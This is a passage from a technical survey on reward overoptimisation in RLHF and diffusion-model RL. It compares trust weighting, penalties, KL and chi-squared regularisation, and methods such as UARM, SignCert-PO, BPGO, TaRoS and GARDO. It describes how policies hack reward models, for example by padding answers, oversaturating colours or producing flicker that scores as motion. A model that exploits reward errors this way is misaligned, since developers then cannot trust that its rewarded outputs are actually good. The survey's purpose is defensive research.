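Dropping the division treats all outputs in a group alike. UARM, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses five steps to give each output its own weight.

1. The reward model predicts a series of quantiles for an answer's rating. Neighbouring quantiles enclose bands of equal probability, and the median serves as the reward.
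2. On held-out ratings, the method counts how many neighbouring bands it needs to cover each true rating, always using the narrowest possible block. It then picks the number that covers 90% of them.
3. For a new answer, the narrowest block with that many bands is the prediction interval. Its width is $\varphi_i$.
4. The width gives a noise variance, $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise},i}^2 = (\varphi_i/1.645)^2$. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards leaves an estimate of the real differences, $\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}^2$, with a small positive constant to keep it above zero.
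5. The advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{noise},i}^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}}.$$

The fraction at the front is the trust weight, which is near one when the interval is narrow and near zero when it is very wide.

The fourth step appears to contain an error. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation and overstates the noise variance fourfold.

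The formula does correct GRPO's habit of amplifying noise. If all answers in a group are equally uncertain, their advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by $\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}/\sigma_r$. When three quarters of the variance is noise, that factor is one half. (The paper states that the formula reduces to standard GRPO in this case, which is true only up to this factor.)

UARM's weighting deals less well with a single overrated answer, the case the paper uses to motivate it. In the example, the prompt is for a brief, practical tip, and the reward model gives a concise answer 8 points and a long, repetitive one full of buzzwords 20. The four answers average 9, so GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 1.66 and the concise one −0.15. UARM should assign the long answer a wide interval and a small weight. But $\mu$ is still the unweighted mean, which the long answer raises to 9, so the concise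 answer remains below average.

The concise answer's penalty can even grow. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the concise answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22, because $\sigma_{\mathrm{signal}}$ is smaller than the standard deviation it replaces.

The table compares ways of handling the long answer. It leaves out the division to keep the arithmetic simple, and gives advantages in points of reward.

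| Treatment of the long answer | Its advantage | Concise answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | +11 | −1 |
| Multiply its advantage by 0.15 | +1.65 | −1 |
| Lower its reward from 20 to 8 | +2 | +2 |
| Remove it before taking the mean | – | +2.67 |

Lowering the reward or removing the answer corrects the baseline for the other answers, which scaling the advantage can't do. A developer who prefers soft weights could get a similar correction by also using them to calculate the mean reward.

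*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how well its method, UARM, and the alternatives predict ratings on the half of the test answers each is most confident about. The experiments don't train a policy, so they don't directly test the abstract's claim that UARM reduces reward hacking. UARM explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternative on each dataset. UARM's uncertainty intervals are therefore informative about answers like those in the training data, but not necessarily about answers from an optimised policy. The paper lists tests during reinforcement learning as future work.

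### Does down-weighting fragile outputs protect a policy?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on text with a gold reward. The baseline already leaves out the division, so the results show what a trust weight adds to that fix.

Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how easily an output's advantage could change sign. For output $j$, the smallest change in the weights of the reward model's final linear layer that brings the advantage to zero has length

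$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $h_j$ is the output's feature vector and $\bar h$ is the group's average. The method multiplies the advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. An output with a small advantage or unusual features therefore counts for less.

Multiplying this out shows that a trust weight can act much like a penalty. A positive advantage becomes $A_j - \varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, and a negative one becomes $A_j + \varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, so the method is pessimistic about outputs above the mean and optimistic about those below it. The weights can also be negative. With $A_j = 1$, a feature distance of 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the new advantage is −0.5, and the policy moves away from an output that the reward model scored above the mean. Negative weights reversed the update direction for between 10% and 50% of outputs, depending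 on the setting.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the final policy's output to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO without the division | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
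| Assistant, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Assistant, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

The weights helped most where ordinary training went badly wrong. With Pythia 1B, the baseline peaked at 55.8% partway through training and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A developer who could stop the baseline at its peak would get most of the benefit, but finding the peak requires the gold reward. The gains were also smaller when the reward model was trained on more comparisons.

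For Pythia 1B, an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement ended at only 6.1%, and larger ensemble members didn't help. Coste and colleagues got much better results with such penalties, so the set-up may partly explain the low figure. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method that keeps the policy close to familiar text reached 78.3%, well above SignCert-PO. The team chose every method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which inflates all the results.

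Most of the benefit of trust weighting did not depend on estimating uncertainty. The smallest weights went mainly to outputs whose scores were near the group's mean, and feature distance varied much less. When Ono and colleagues based the weights on the size of the advantage alone, the Pythia 1B policy ended at 54.3%. Adding the features raised that by about six points. The rest of the benefit came from ignoring near-ties, which GRPO would have amplified by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

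### BPGO: trusting prompts that score well

Bayesian Prior-Guided Optimization (BPGO) is a method for image and video generators that weights whole prompts. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Trust*, start from the fact that many different videos can fit one description, which makes scores for matching the text ambiguous. BPGO compares the average reward $\bar R_i$ of prompt $i$'s group with an expected reward $R_{\mathrm{prior}}$, and multiplies the group's loss by

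$$w_i = 1+\alpha\big[2\,\sigma\big(k(\bar R_i-R_{\mathrm{prior}})\big)-1\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes and $\alpha$ sets its range. With $\alpha = 0.5$, weights lie between 0.5 and 1.5. A group that scores exactly as expected gets a weight of 1, and a group with $k(\bar R_i-R_{\mathrm{prior}}) = 1$ gets a weight of 1.23.

For text-to-video, the expected reward comes from the starting model's outputs; for image-to-video, from how well the first frame matches the text; and for images, from a running average of rewards during training.

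BPGO also adds a second loss, calculated from stretched rewards:

$$\tilde R = \big[\lambda(R-R_{\mathrm{prior}})+\mathbf 1\{R>R_{\mathrm{prior}}\}\big]e^{R}.$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for rewards above the expected reward $R_{\mathrm{prior}}$ and 0 otherwise, so the stretched reward jumps at $R_{\mathrm{prior}}$, where scores are most ambiguous. Liu and colleagues, however, describe this step as spreading out confident scores and compressing ambiguous ones. With an expected reward of 0.250 and $\lambda = 1$, a group's rewards of 0.249, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.251 become about 0, 0, 0 and 1.29 after stretching. This gives the top output an advantage of 1.73, even higher than under GRPO.

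The experiments used Wan2.1 for text-to-video, Wan2.2 for image-to-video and FLUX for images. The training reward for both video tasks was VideoCLIP-XL, a network that scores how well a video matches a text. For images, it was HPSv2. The table pairs each training reward with a held-out score, which for video is VideoAlign's overall score.

| Version | Text-to-video: reward | VideoAlign | Image-to-video: reward | VideoAlign | Images: HPSv2 | ImageReward |
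|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.656 | 0.094 | 2.673 | −0.762 | 0.240 | 1.148 |
| GRPO | 2.671 | −0.541 | 2.071 | −1.893 | 0.256 | 1.061 |
| Trust weight only | 2.704 | −0.484 | 2.668 | −0.843 | 0.258 | 1.079 |
| Stretched reward only | 2.684 | 0.088 | 2.068 | −1.657 | 0.256 | 1.238 |
| BPGO (both) | 2.679 | −0.048 | 2.686 | −1.049 | 0.243 | 1.214 |

In text-to-video, GRPO raised the training reward but greatly lowered the held-out score, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. BPGO recovered 78% of that drop but still ended below the base model. The trust weight on its own recovered only 9%, while the stretched reward recovered nearly all of it.

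These differences may be mostly chance. The team also tested several values of $\alpha$ using the trust weight alone. The VideoAlign score was 0.039 at $\alpha = 0.1$, −0.484 at 0.5, 0.098 at 0.7 and −0.012 at 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.1$ every weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so training is almost the same as ordinary GRPO, yet the score is 0.58 higher than GRPO's. Run-to-run variation of about half a point is a more plausible explanation than such small changes in weight having so large an effect. With only 100 test samples, the table isn't enough to establish what BPGO's parts contribute to text-to-video.

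In the image-to-video comparison, GRPO's own training reward fell from 2.67 to 2.07, which looks like a training collapse, so the comparison doesn't isolate overoptimisation. The trust weight appears to have prevented the collapse, while the stretched reward alone did not, which suggests that the weight may help with stability. Training with the weight still didn't improve on the base model's VideoAlign score.

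For images, BPGO raised HPSv2 by about a fifth as much as GRPO did. Part of its higher ImageReward score could therefore come from optimising less, and a fair test would compare it with a GRPO checkpoint that has the same HPSv2 score. The stretched reward alone did better than GRPO in such a comparison, with about the same HPSv2 score and a much higher ImageReward score. The trust weight alone scored nearly the same as GRPO on both.

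### Is a high score a sign of reliability?

BPGO's weight depends only on the reward, so it arguably measures how well the generator scores rather than how reliable those scores are. Suppose an image generator learns that oversaturated colours raise its HPSv2 score, and every image it produces for one prompt has them. The group's average reward rises above the expected reward, so BPGO increases the weight on the prompt where the reward model is most wrong. BPGO also reduces the weight on a difficult prompt that the generator usually gets wrong, even if the scores for that prompt are accurate.

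A group's average score may still be a rough guide to reliability, because differences between scores may reflect real details when videos clearly match their descriptions but be arbitrary when they don't. *Learning What to Trust* doesn't test this, but a developer could check whether the reward model agrees with people more often on the groups with higher weights. Ono and colleagues made a comparable check with their gold model and found that outputs with a larger $\Delta_j$ had more reliable advantage signs.

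Comparing averages across prompts also brings back the per-prompt constant that GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. For images, BPGO compares each group with a running average over many prompts, so a prompt that tends to get high HPSv2 scores gets a high weight throughout training, whether or not those scores are reliable. If the expected reward were instead the starting model's average on the same prompt, the constant would cancel and the weight would measure improvement since the start of training. That would be more meaningful, but reward hacking would also raise the weight.

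A recent method for text mixes quality and confidence in the same way. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, train a language model on questions that it writes and grades itself. Each PPO update for an answer has the weight

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\big(v\,c_V\,c_J,\;0.1,\;1\big),$$

where $v$ is the question's quality score, $c_V$ is the model's confidence in that score and $c_J$ is its confidence in the grade. Confidence is one minus the entropy of the next-token distribution, divided by the largest possible entropy and averaged over the tokens. That scale is very forgiving. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model torn evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" still has a confidence of 0.94 at that token, so $v$ may often matter more than the model's doubts.

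Wei and colleagues report that removing the weights lowered the average mathematics score of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 79.6 to 69.3. But they also report that the same model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 44% to 95% after it trained on questions it had made up. A gain that large suggests a fault in the evaluation, so the ablation is weak evidence that the weights help.

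### TaRoS: weighting the parts of a video reward

When a video reward adds up several scores with fixed weights, the generator can raise one score at the expense of another. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaRoS, which recalculates the weights for every group of videos.

It first measures how far component $j$ separates the $G$ videos in a group, using the Hoyer index:

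$$S_j = \frac{\sqrt G - \lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf r_j\rVert_2}{\sqrt G-1}.$$

The numerator compares the sum of the scores' absolute values with the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The index is 0.000008 for the rewards 0.249, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.251, and 0.21 for 0.15, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.85. TaRoS can therefore distinguish the two groups that GRPO treats alike. But the index depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 points to every score in the second group cuts it from 0.21 to 0.0006, even though the differences between the scores stay the same.

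Each component then gets a utility and a weight:

$$g_j = h(\bar r_j-\tau_j)+\beta\,(S_j-S_{j+1}), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{g_\ell}}.$$

The function $h$ is a smooth step such as a sigmoid, $\tau_j$ is a threshold for the component's average score $\bar r_j$, and $\beta$ here sets the influence of separation. The components follow a fixed order that starts with visual quality, and for the last one $S_{j+1}$ is zero. The method adds the weighted scores for each video, then applies GRPO's usual normalisation.

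With $\beta = 0.3$, a value the team tested, separation changes the weights only slightly. Three components equally far above their thresholds, with separations of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.10, get weights of about 31%, 34% and 34%. A component's average score matters a little more. With a plain sigmoid and a threshold of 0.75, a component averaging 0.95 gets about 10% more weight than one averaging 0.55. This raises the same objection as BPGO, since a component that the generator has learned to exploit will have a high average and so gain weight.

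TaRoS also keeps the division by the group's standard deviation. If one component no longer separates the videos, lowering its weight gives the others more influence. If no component separates them, the weighted sum varies very little across the group, and the division restores a full-sized update. A weighting scheme that ends with this normalisation can shift trust among components, but it can't shrink the update when trust in all of them is low.

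TaRoS showed modest, mostly positive results compared with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for visual generators that uses fixed weights. With VideoAlign as the reward, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 had a total VBench score of 79.58 before training, 79.46 after DanceGRPO and 79.84 after TaRoS. With a large vision-language model as the judge, the score was 79.72 after DanceGRPO and 80.56 after TaRoS.

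An experiment with three VideoAlign components shows the trade-off more directly.

| Version | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with text | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

Under fixed weights, visual quality fell slightly while the other two components rose. TaRoS raised all three. But training optimised these same scores, and the only held-out score barely differs between the methods, so the table shows a better balance within the reward but provides little evidence about overoptimisation.

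The team also asked 65 people to compare videos from TaRoS with videos from the base model. For visual quality, they preferred TaRoS in 52% of comparisons and the base model in 17%. For motion, the figures were 48% and 19%. These results suggest that training helped, but they don't show whether the weights did, because the raters saw no videos from DanceGRPO. The detailed VBench results for Wan2.1 also leave out dynamic degree, the measure most likely to reveal a loss of movement.

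### Stopping each component at a target

An older approach reduces a component's influence once its score is high enough. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward. The developer first trains several policies without a KL penalty and plots the reward against a gold score. The reward at which the gold score stops improving is the proxy point, and the most cautious of these points becomes the target $\theta_j$. The developer then trains a new policy that stays close to the original while meeting the target:

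$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[r_j]=\theta_j \;\text{ for each } j.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\mu_j$ acts as the weight of component $j$. After each step, of size $\eta$, training updates it by

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j+\eta\,\big(\theta_j-\mathbb E_\pi[r_j]\big).$$

With a target of 0.7 and $\eta = 0.1$, an average of 0.5 raises the multiplier by 0.02 and an average of 0.8 lowers it by 0.01. A component above its target loses weight, and if the multiplier turns negative, training pushes the score back down. TaRoS's level term does the opposite. The older rule makes more sense for preventing overoptimisation, because the aim is to stop a score from rising past its useful range.

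The targets are hard to find because doing so requires a gold score or many human judgements, and a target found with one policy may not suit another. Combining components could also shift the point where each stops being useful.

Work from 2026 more often sets minimum scores. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises a primary reward while requiring every other component to reach a threshold $b_j$. For a video generator, a minimum for motion would stop training from improving visual quality by producing near-still clips. But a minimum doesn't limit the primary reward, so the generator can still exploit that reward's errors as long as the other scores meet their thresholds. It can also meet the motion threshold with flicker if the motion score counts flicker as motion.

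### Weighting preference pairs in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to discount, but a developer can weight its training pairs. Let $m_i$ be the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected outputs in pair $i$. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i\log\sigma(m_i),$$

and pair $i$ pushes its gap upwards with a force of $w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)$. A doubtful pair with a weight of 0.5 exerts half the force, but the force never reaches zero. If nothing else in the data opposes that pair, the loss keeps falling as $m_i$ grows without limit, whatever the weight.

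Weights change the best gap when pairs conflict. Suppose two annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. With equal weights, the best gap is zero. If the developer gives the first annotator a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.25, the best gap is $\log 4$, or 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for the first annotator's choice.

For uncertainty about a single label, softening the label works better than weighting it. If the developer believes that a fraction $q$ of people prefer the chosen output, the loss becomes

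$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.75$ that gap is 1.1, and training has no reason to go beyond it. Hahami and colleagues' advice to train reward models on the proportion of people who prefer each answer carries over directly to DPO. Weights suit doubts about whether a label is worth using, while soft labels suit real disagreement between people.

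Neither method stops DPO from moving probability to outputs that no annotator saw.

The same losses work for diffusion and flow models, but each training step measures prediction errors at one random noise level, so the generator's own gap is a noisy guide to how doubtful a pair is. Agreement between annotators or between reward models should give steadier weights. The generator refines details at low noise levels, so a developer who doubts only the judgements about detail could reduce the weight at those levels and leave it unchanged at high ones.

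Xu and colleagues filtered video pairs, which amounts to giving each pair a weight of zero or one, and this restored some of the motion that ordinary DPO had lost. For text, Ono and colleagues' results suggest that there is less overoptimisation for weights to prevent in DPO than in GRPO. Their unweighted DPO policy for Pythia 1B fell from 52.3% at its best to 49.2% at the end, a much smaller drop than that of GRPO without the division.

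### Filters, soft weights and penalties

Filters, soft weights and penalties protect against different errors. Filtering out prompts whose rewards hardly vary removes noise and takes little computation, but it doesn't remove reward hacking. A group in which one of eight images exploits the reward model has a large spread of rewards, so it passes the filter. Filtering individual outputs before calculating the group's mean corrects the baseline, but it also discards good outputs that differ from the reward model's training data.

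Soft weights lose less information, but their effect fades over a long run. A thousand updates with a weight of 0.1 move the model about as far as a hundred at full strength. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so only differences between weights matter, and lowering every weight by the same factor changes almost nothing. A developer who distrusts the reward model as a whole needs a smaller learning rate, a stronger KL penalty or fewer steps.

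A penalty on the reward, such as the variance penalties used with ensembles, has a lasting effect because it changes which output scores highest. It also does more damage than a weight when the uncertainty estimate is wrong, since a good output with a large penalty keeps scoring too low however long training continues. Penalties are therefore better for errors a developer has identified, such as excessive length, and weights are better for vague doubts about noisy scores. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, when the KL coefficient was only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed even with their sign-based weights, as it did without them.

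## How much does it help to keep the model close to where it started?

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, on the assumption that the reward model is most reliable on outputs the reference model often produces. Unlike reward penalties and trust weights, it doesn't require an estimate of where the reward model is wrong.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward. If the reference model is equally likely to produce two outputs and the reward model scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy is more likely to produce the worse one. A larger $\beta$ only weakens this bias.

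In effect, $\beta$ sets how far the policy ends up from the reference model. If the proxy rewards of the reference model's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ from that model, so halving $\beta$ quadruples the divergence. With $\sigma = 1$, a $\beta$ of 0.35 gives a divergence of about 4 nats, where true quality peaks in the made-up best-of-n curve used earlier. A $\beta$ of 0.18 gives about 15 nats, where that curve has lost nearly all of the gain.

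### Is the penalty more than a way to stop early?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores, which widened the gap between the two. The team warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

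Theory predicts the higher proxy score. The exact solution to the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence from the starting model, while an unpenalised run also changes the model in ways that don't affect that reward. The penalty therefore raises the proxy score at a given divergence, which need not raise the gold score.

Later experiments look more favourable to keeping the model close to where it started. PPO can collapse without a KL penalty, as the summarisation runs of Xu, Kang and colleagues showed. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training lowered this to 9.16 without a KL penalty and raised it to 16.81 with one.

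An image experiment in *PRDP* (2024) used the LAION aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, as the reward. DDPO without a KL penalty produced similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, whose formulation includes the penalty, still produced the requested animals. The two runs used different algorithms, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. The results here come from comparing policies at the end of training, when an unpenalised policy has usually moved much further from its starting point. They show that a penalty beats unrestricted training, but an unpenalised run stopped at the right moment might have done as well.

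An experiment in the appendix of *GARDO* comes closer to a fair comparison. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need the probabilities of denoising steps, and checked the images with HPSv3, a newer version of the Human Preference Score. Without a penalty, 400 steps raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty, 1,200 steps raised GenEval to 0.90 and HPSv3 to 10.04. The two GenEval scores are similar, so the penalty seems to have done more than slow training down. However, the paper doesn't give the unpenalised model's HPSv3 score when it passed 0.90 on GenEval, which may have been higher than 5.66.

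The type of reward may explain why the penalty helped more here. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold models both scored the overall quality of an answer. GenEval doesn't measure image quality, so an image can lose detail without losing reward. The KL penalty helps preserve qualities that the reward leaves out.

### When can a policy hack the reward without moving?

Even a strong KL penalty can fail if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this from four premises in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

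1. The proxy reward $U$ is the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$.
2. Among the reference model's outputs, true quality has a light tail, which means that very high values become rare at least exponentially fast.
3. The error has a heavy tail, which thins out more slowly than any exponential, and this gives the proxy reward a heavy tail too.
4. The reward depends only on the finished output, and the policy can learn any distribution over outputs. Both are reasonable assumptions for a language model.

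A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true quality is no better than that model's.

To construct such a policy, take all outputs with a proxy reward above some high threshold $t$. The reference model produces one of them with a tiny probability $q$. Raise that probability to $c/t$ and scale down everything else to match. The average proxy reward rises by at least about $c$, because each of these outputs is worth more than $t$. The cost is

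$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose $q = t^{-3}$ and $c = 5$. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of an extreme output from one in a billion to 0.5%. Its average proxy reward rises by about 7.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats from the reference model. At a threshold of 100,000, the same gain requires about 0.001 nats. Under the second premise, a policy this close to the reference model can't have a very different average true quality. With an exponential tail, a gain of 5 points requires about 5 nats however high the threshold is.

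Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of true quality. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. With independence, the error factor $e^{X/\beta}$ doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so true quality rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward. This result can fail if errors only average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, errors occur only on mediocre outputs but are large there, so extremely high scores come mostly from mediocre outputs and true quality levels off.

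The third premise doesn't seem to hold for the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. They scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, and the scores were roughly normal. Random strings of tokens gave a less clear result. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the Llama model and would gain only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

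The proof also shows only that these policies exist. They are hard to find with reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce a one-in-a-billion output until it has sampled it. A bounded reward, such as the probability of beating a reference answer, removes the problem.

If reward models have light tails, something else must cause the decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, because outputs that trigger a reward model's faults also tend to be bad. For example, padding an answer can raise its score while making it worse, and a KL penalty can't separate the two effects.

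### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to outputs the reference model rarely produces. The $\chi^2$ divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

If the policy makes an output 1,000 times as likely as before, the value averaged for that output is 6.9 in the KL divergence and 1,000 in the $\chi^2$ divergence.

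The proposal rests on a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference model's outputs, and measure the policy's gain in each reward in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder with variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can't gain more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in any quantity with variance 1, so the remainder adds at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by $\rho$ gives the bound.

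The $\chi^2$ penalty also rules out the heavy-tail construction. Raising the probability of a set of outputs from $q$ to $p$ adds a penalty of about $p^2/q$, which is 25,000 in the example where the KL divergence was 0.07. If the proxy reward has finite variance, this penalty grows without limit as the threshold rises.

With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, the bound guarantees an improvement from best-of-n only up to about 20 samples, or 2 nats of KL divergence. True quality may still be rising beyond that, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

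In the language model experiment, the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength was 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty and 16.81 with KL. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for $\chi^2$, so the difference in reward could easily be chance. Almost all of the benefit came from having some penalty, since the unpenalised policy lost more than seven points.

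A $\chi^2$ penalty can also heavily penalise harmless changes. If each token in a 500-token answer becomes 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely. This is a difference of about 10 nats under KL, but an enormous one under $\chi^2$.

### Why diffusion models use a sum over denoising steps

Both divergences need the probability of a finished output. In a diffusion model only the denoising steps have tractable probabilities, so developers penalise the steps. The objective in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), for example, subtracts a KL term at every step. The sum of these terms is the divergence between whole denoising paths, which splits into two parts:

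$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{paths}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{images}) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{paths that end in } x_0)\big].$$

Limiting the sum also limits how far the images can move, but the sum includes every change in how the generator reaches an image, even if the images stay the same.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) identifies another shortcoming of the usual penalty, which sums the squared differences between the original and fine-tuned models' noise predictions and weights every step equally. The early steps determine the composition, so a developer who wants to preserve variety but improve the finish should penalise changes to them more than changes to the late steps. The variational objective partly does this, because its discount factor shrinks the KL terms of later steps.

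The right penalty strength also varies between models. Jena and colleagues got the best-looking images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. The larger SDXL worked well at 10, a value at which the smaller model broke down. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to test.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) avoids using the paths. It adds noise to a finished image, compares how well the two models predict how to remove it, and uses the difference in their errors in place of the log-ratio of their probabilities. This measure doesn't depend on how the generator made the image, but it is an approximation and no longer an upper bound.

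### GARDO: penalising only the suspect images

GARDO, released in December 2025, is based on the idea that only images with misleading rewards need a KL penalty. It combines a test for suspect images, a moving reference model and a bonus for variety, and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

To find suspect images, GARDO compares rankings. Let $w(R(x))$ be the share of other images in the batch that image $x$ beats on score $R$. The disagreement score is

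$$\mathcal{U}(x) = w\big(R_{\text{proxy}}(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(R_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)\big) + w\big(R_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% on the LAION aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward gets a score of 0.70. An image that does well on all three gets a score near zero. The method uses ranks, so the three measures don't need a common scale. It ignores images that the proxy underrates.

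GARDO's score measures something different from an ensemble's uncertainty. If the proxy checks whether a sign is legible, the score will flag a plain picture of a legible sign as suspect, even though the proxy scored it correctly. GARDO therefore protects general image quality more than it detects errors in the proxy.

GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest disagreement scores. Another rule is meant to raise that share when the average score reaches a new high and lower it when the average reaches a new low. As published, this rule can't track disagreement. Unless two images tie, comparing them produces one win, so each scorer's win rates average about one half and the disagreement scores average zero.

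GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 training steps. The penalty therefore restrains the policy's movement since the last reset, but not its total distance from the original model. KL grows with the square of the distance, so if the policy moved equally far in the same direction in each of 20 intervals between resets, its final divergence from the original would be about 400 times the divergence from one interval. Any fault the policy has learned by the time of a reset also becomes part of the new reference.

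To encourage variety, GARDO compares the images for one prompt using features from DINOv3, a vision network. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a good image that nearly duplicates another gets little reinforcement. Negative advantages stay the same, so bad images gain nothing from being unusual. The distances are usually well below 1, so this step also weakens the reinforcement of good images relative to the push away from bad ones.

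The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 steps of training on text rendering or 2,000 steps on GenEval. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Version | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
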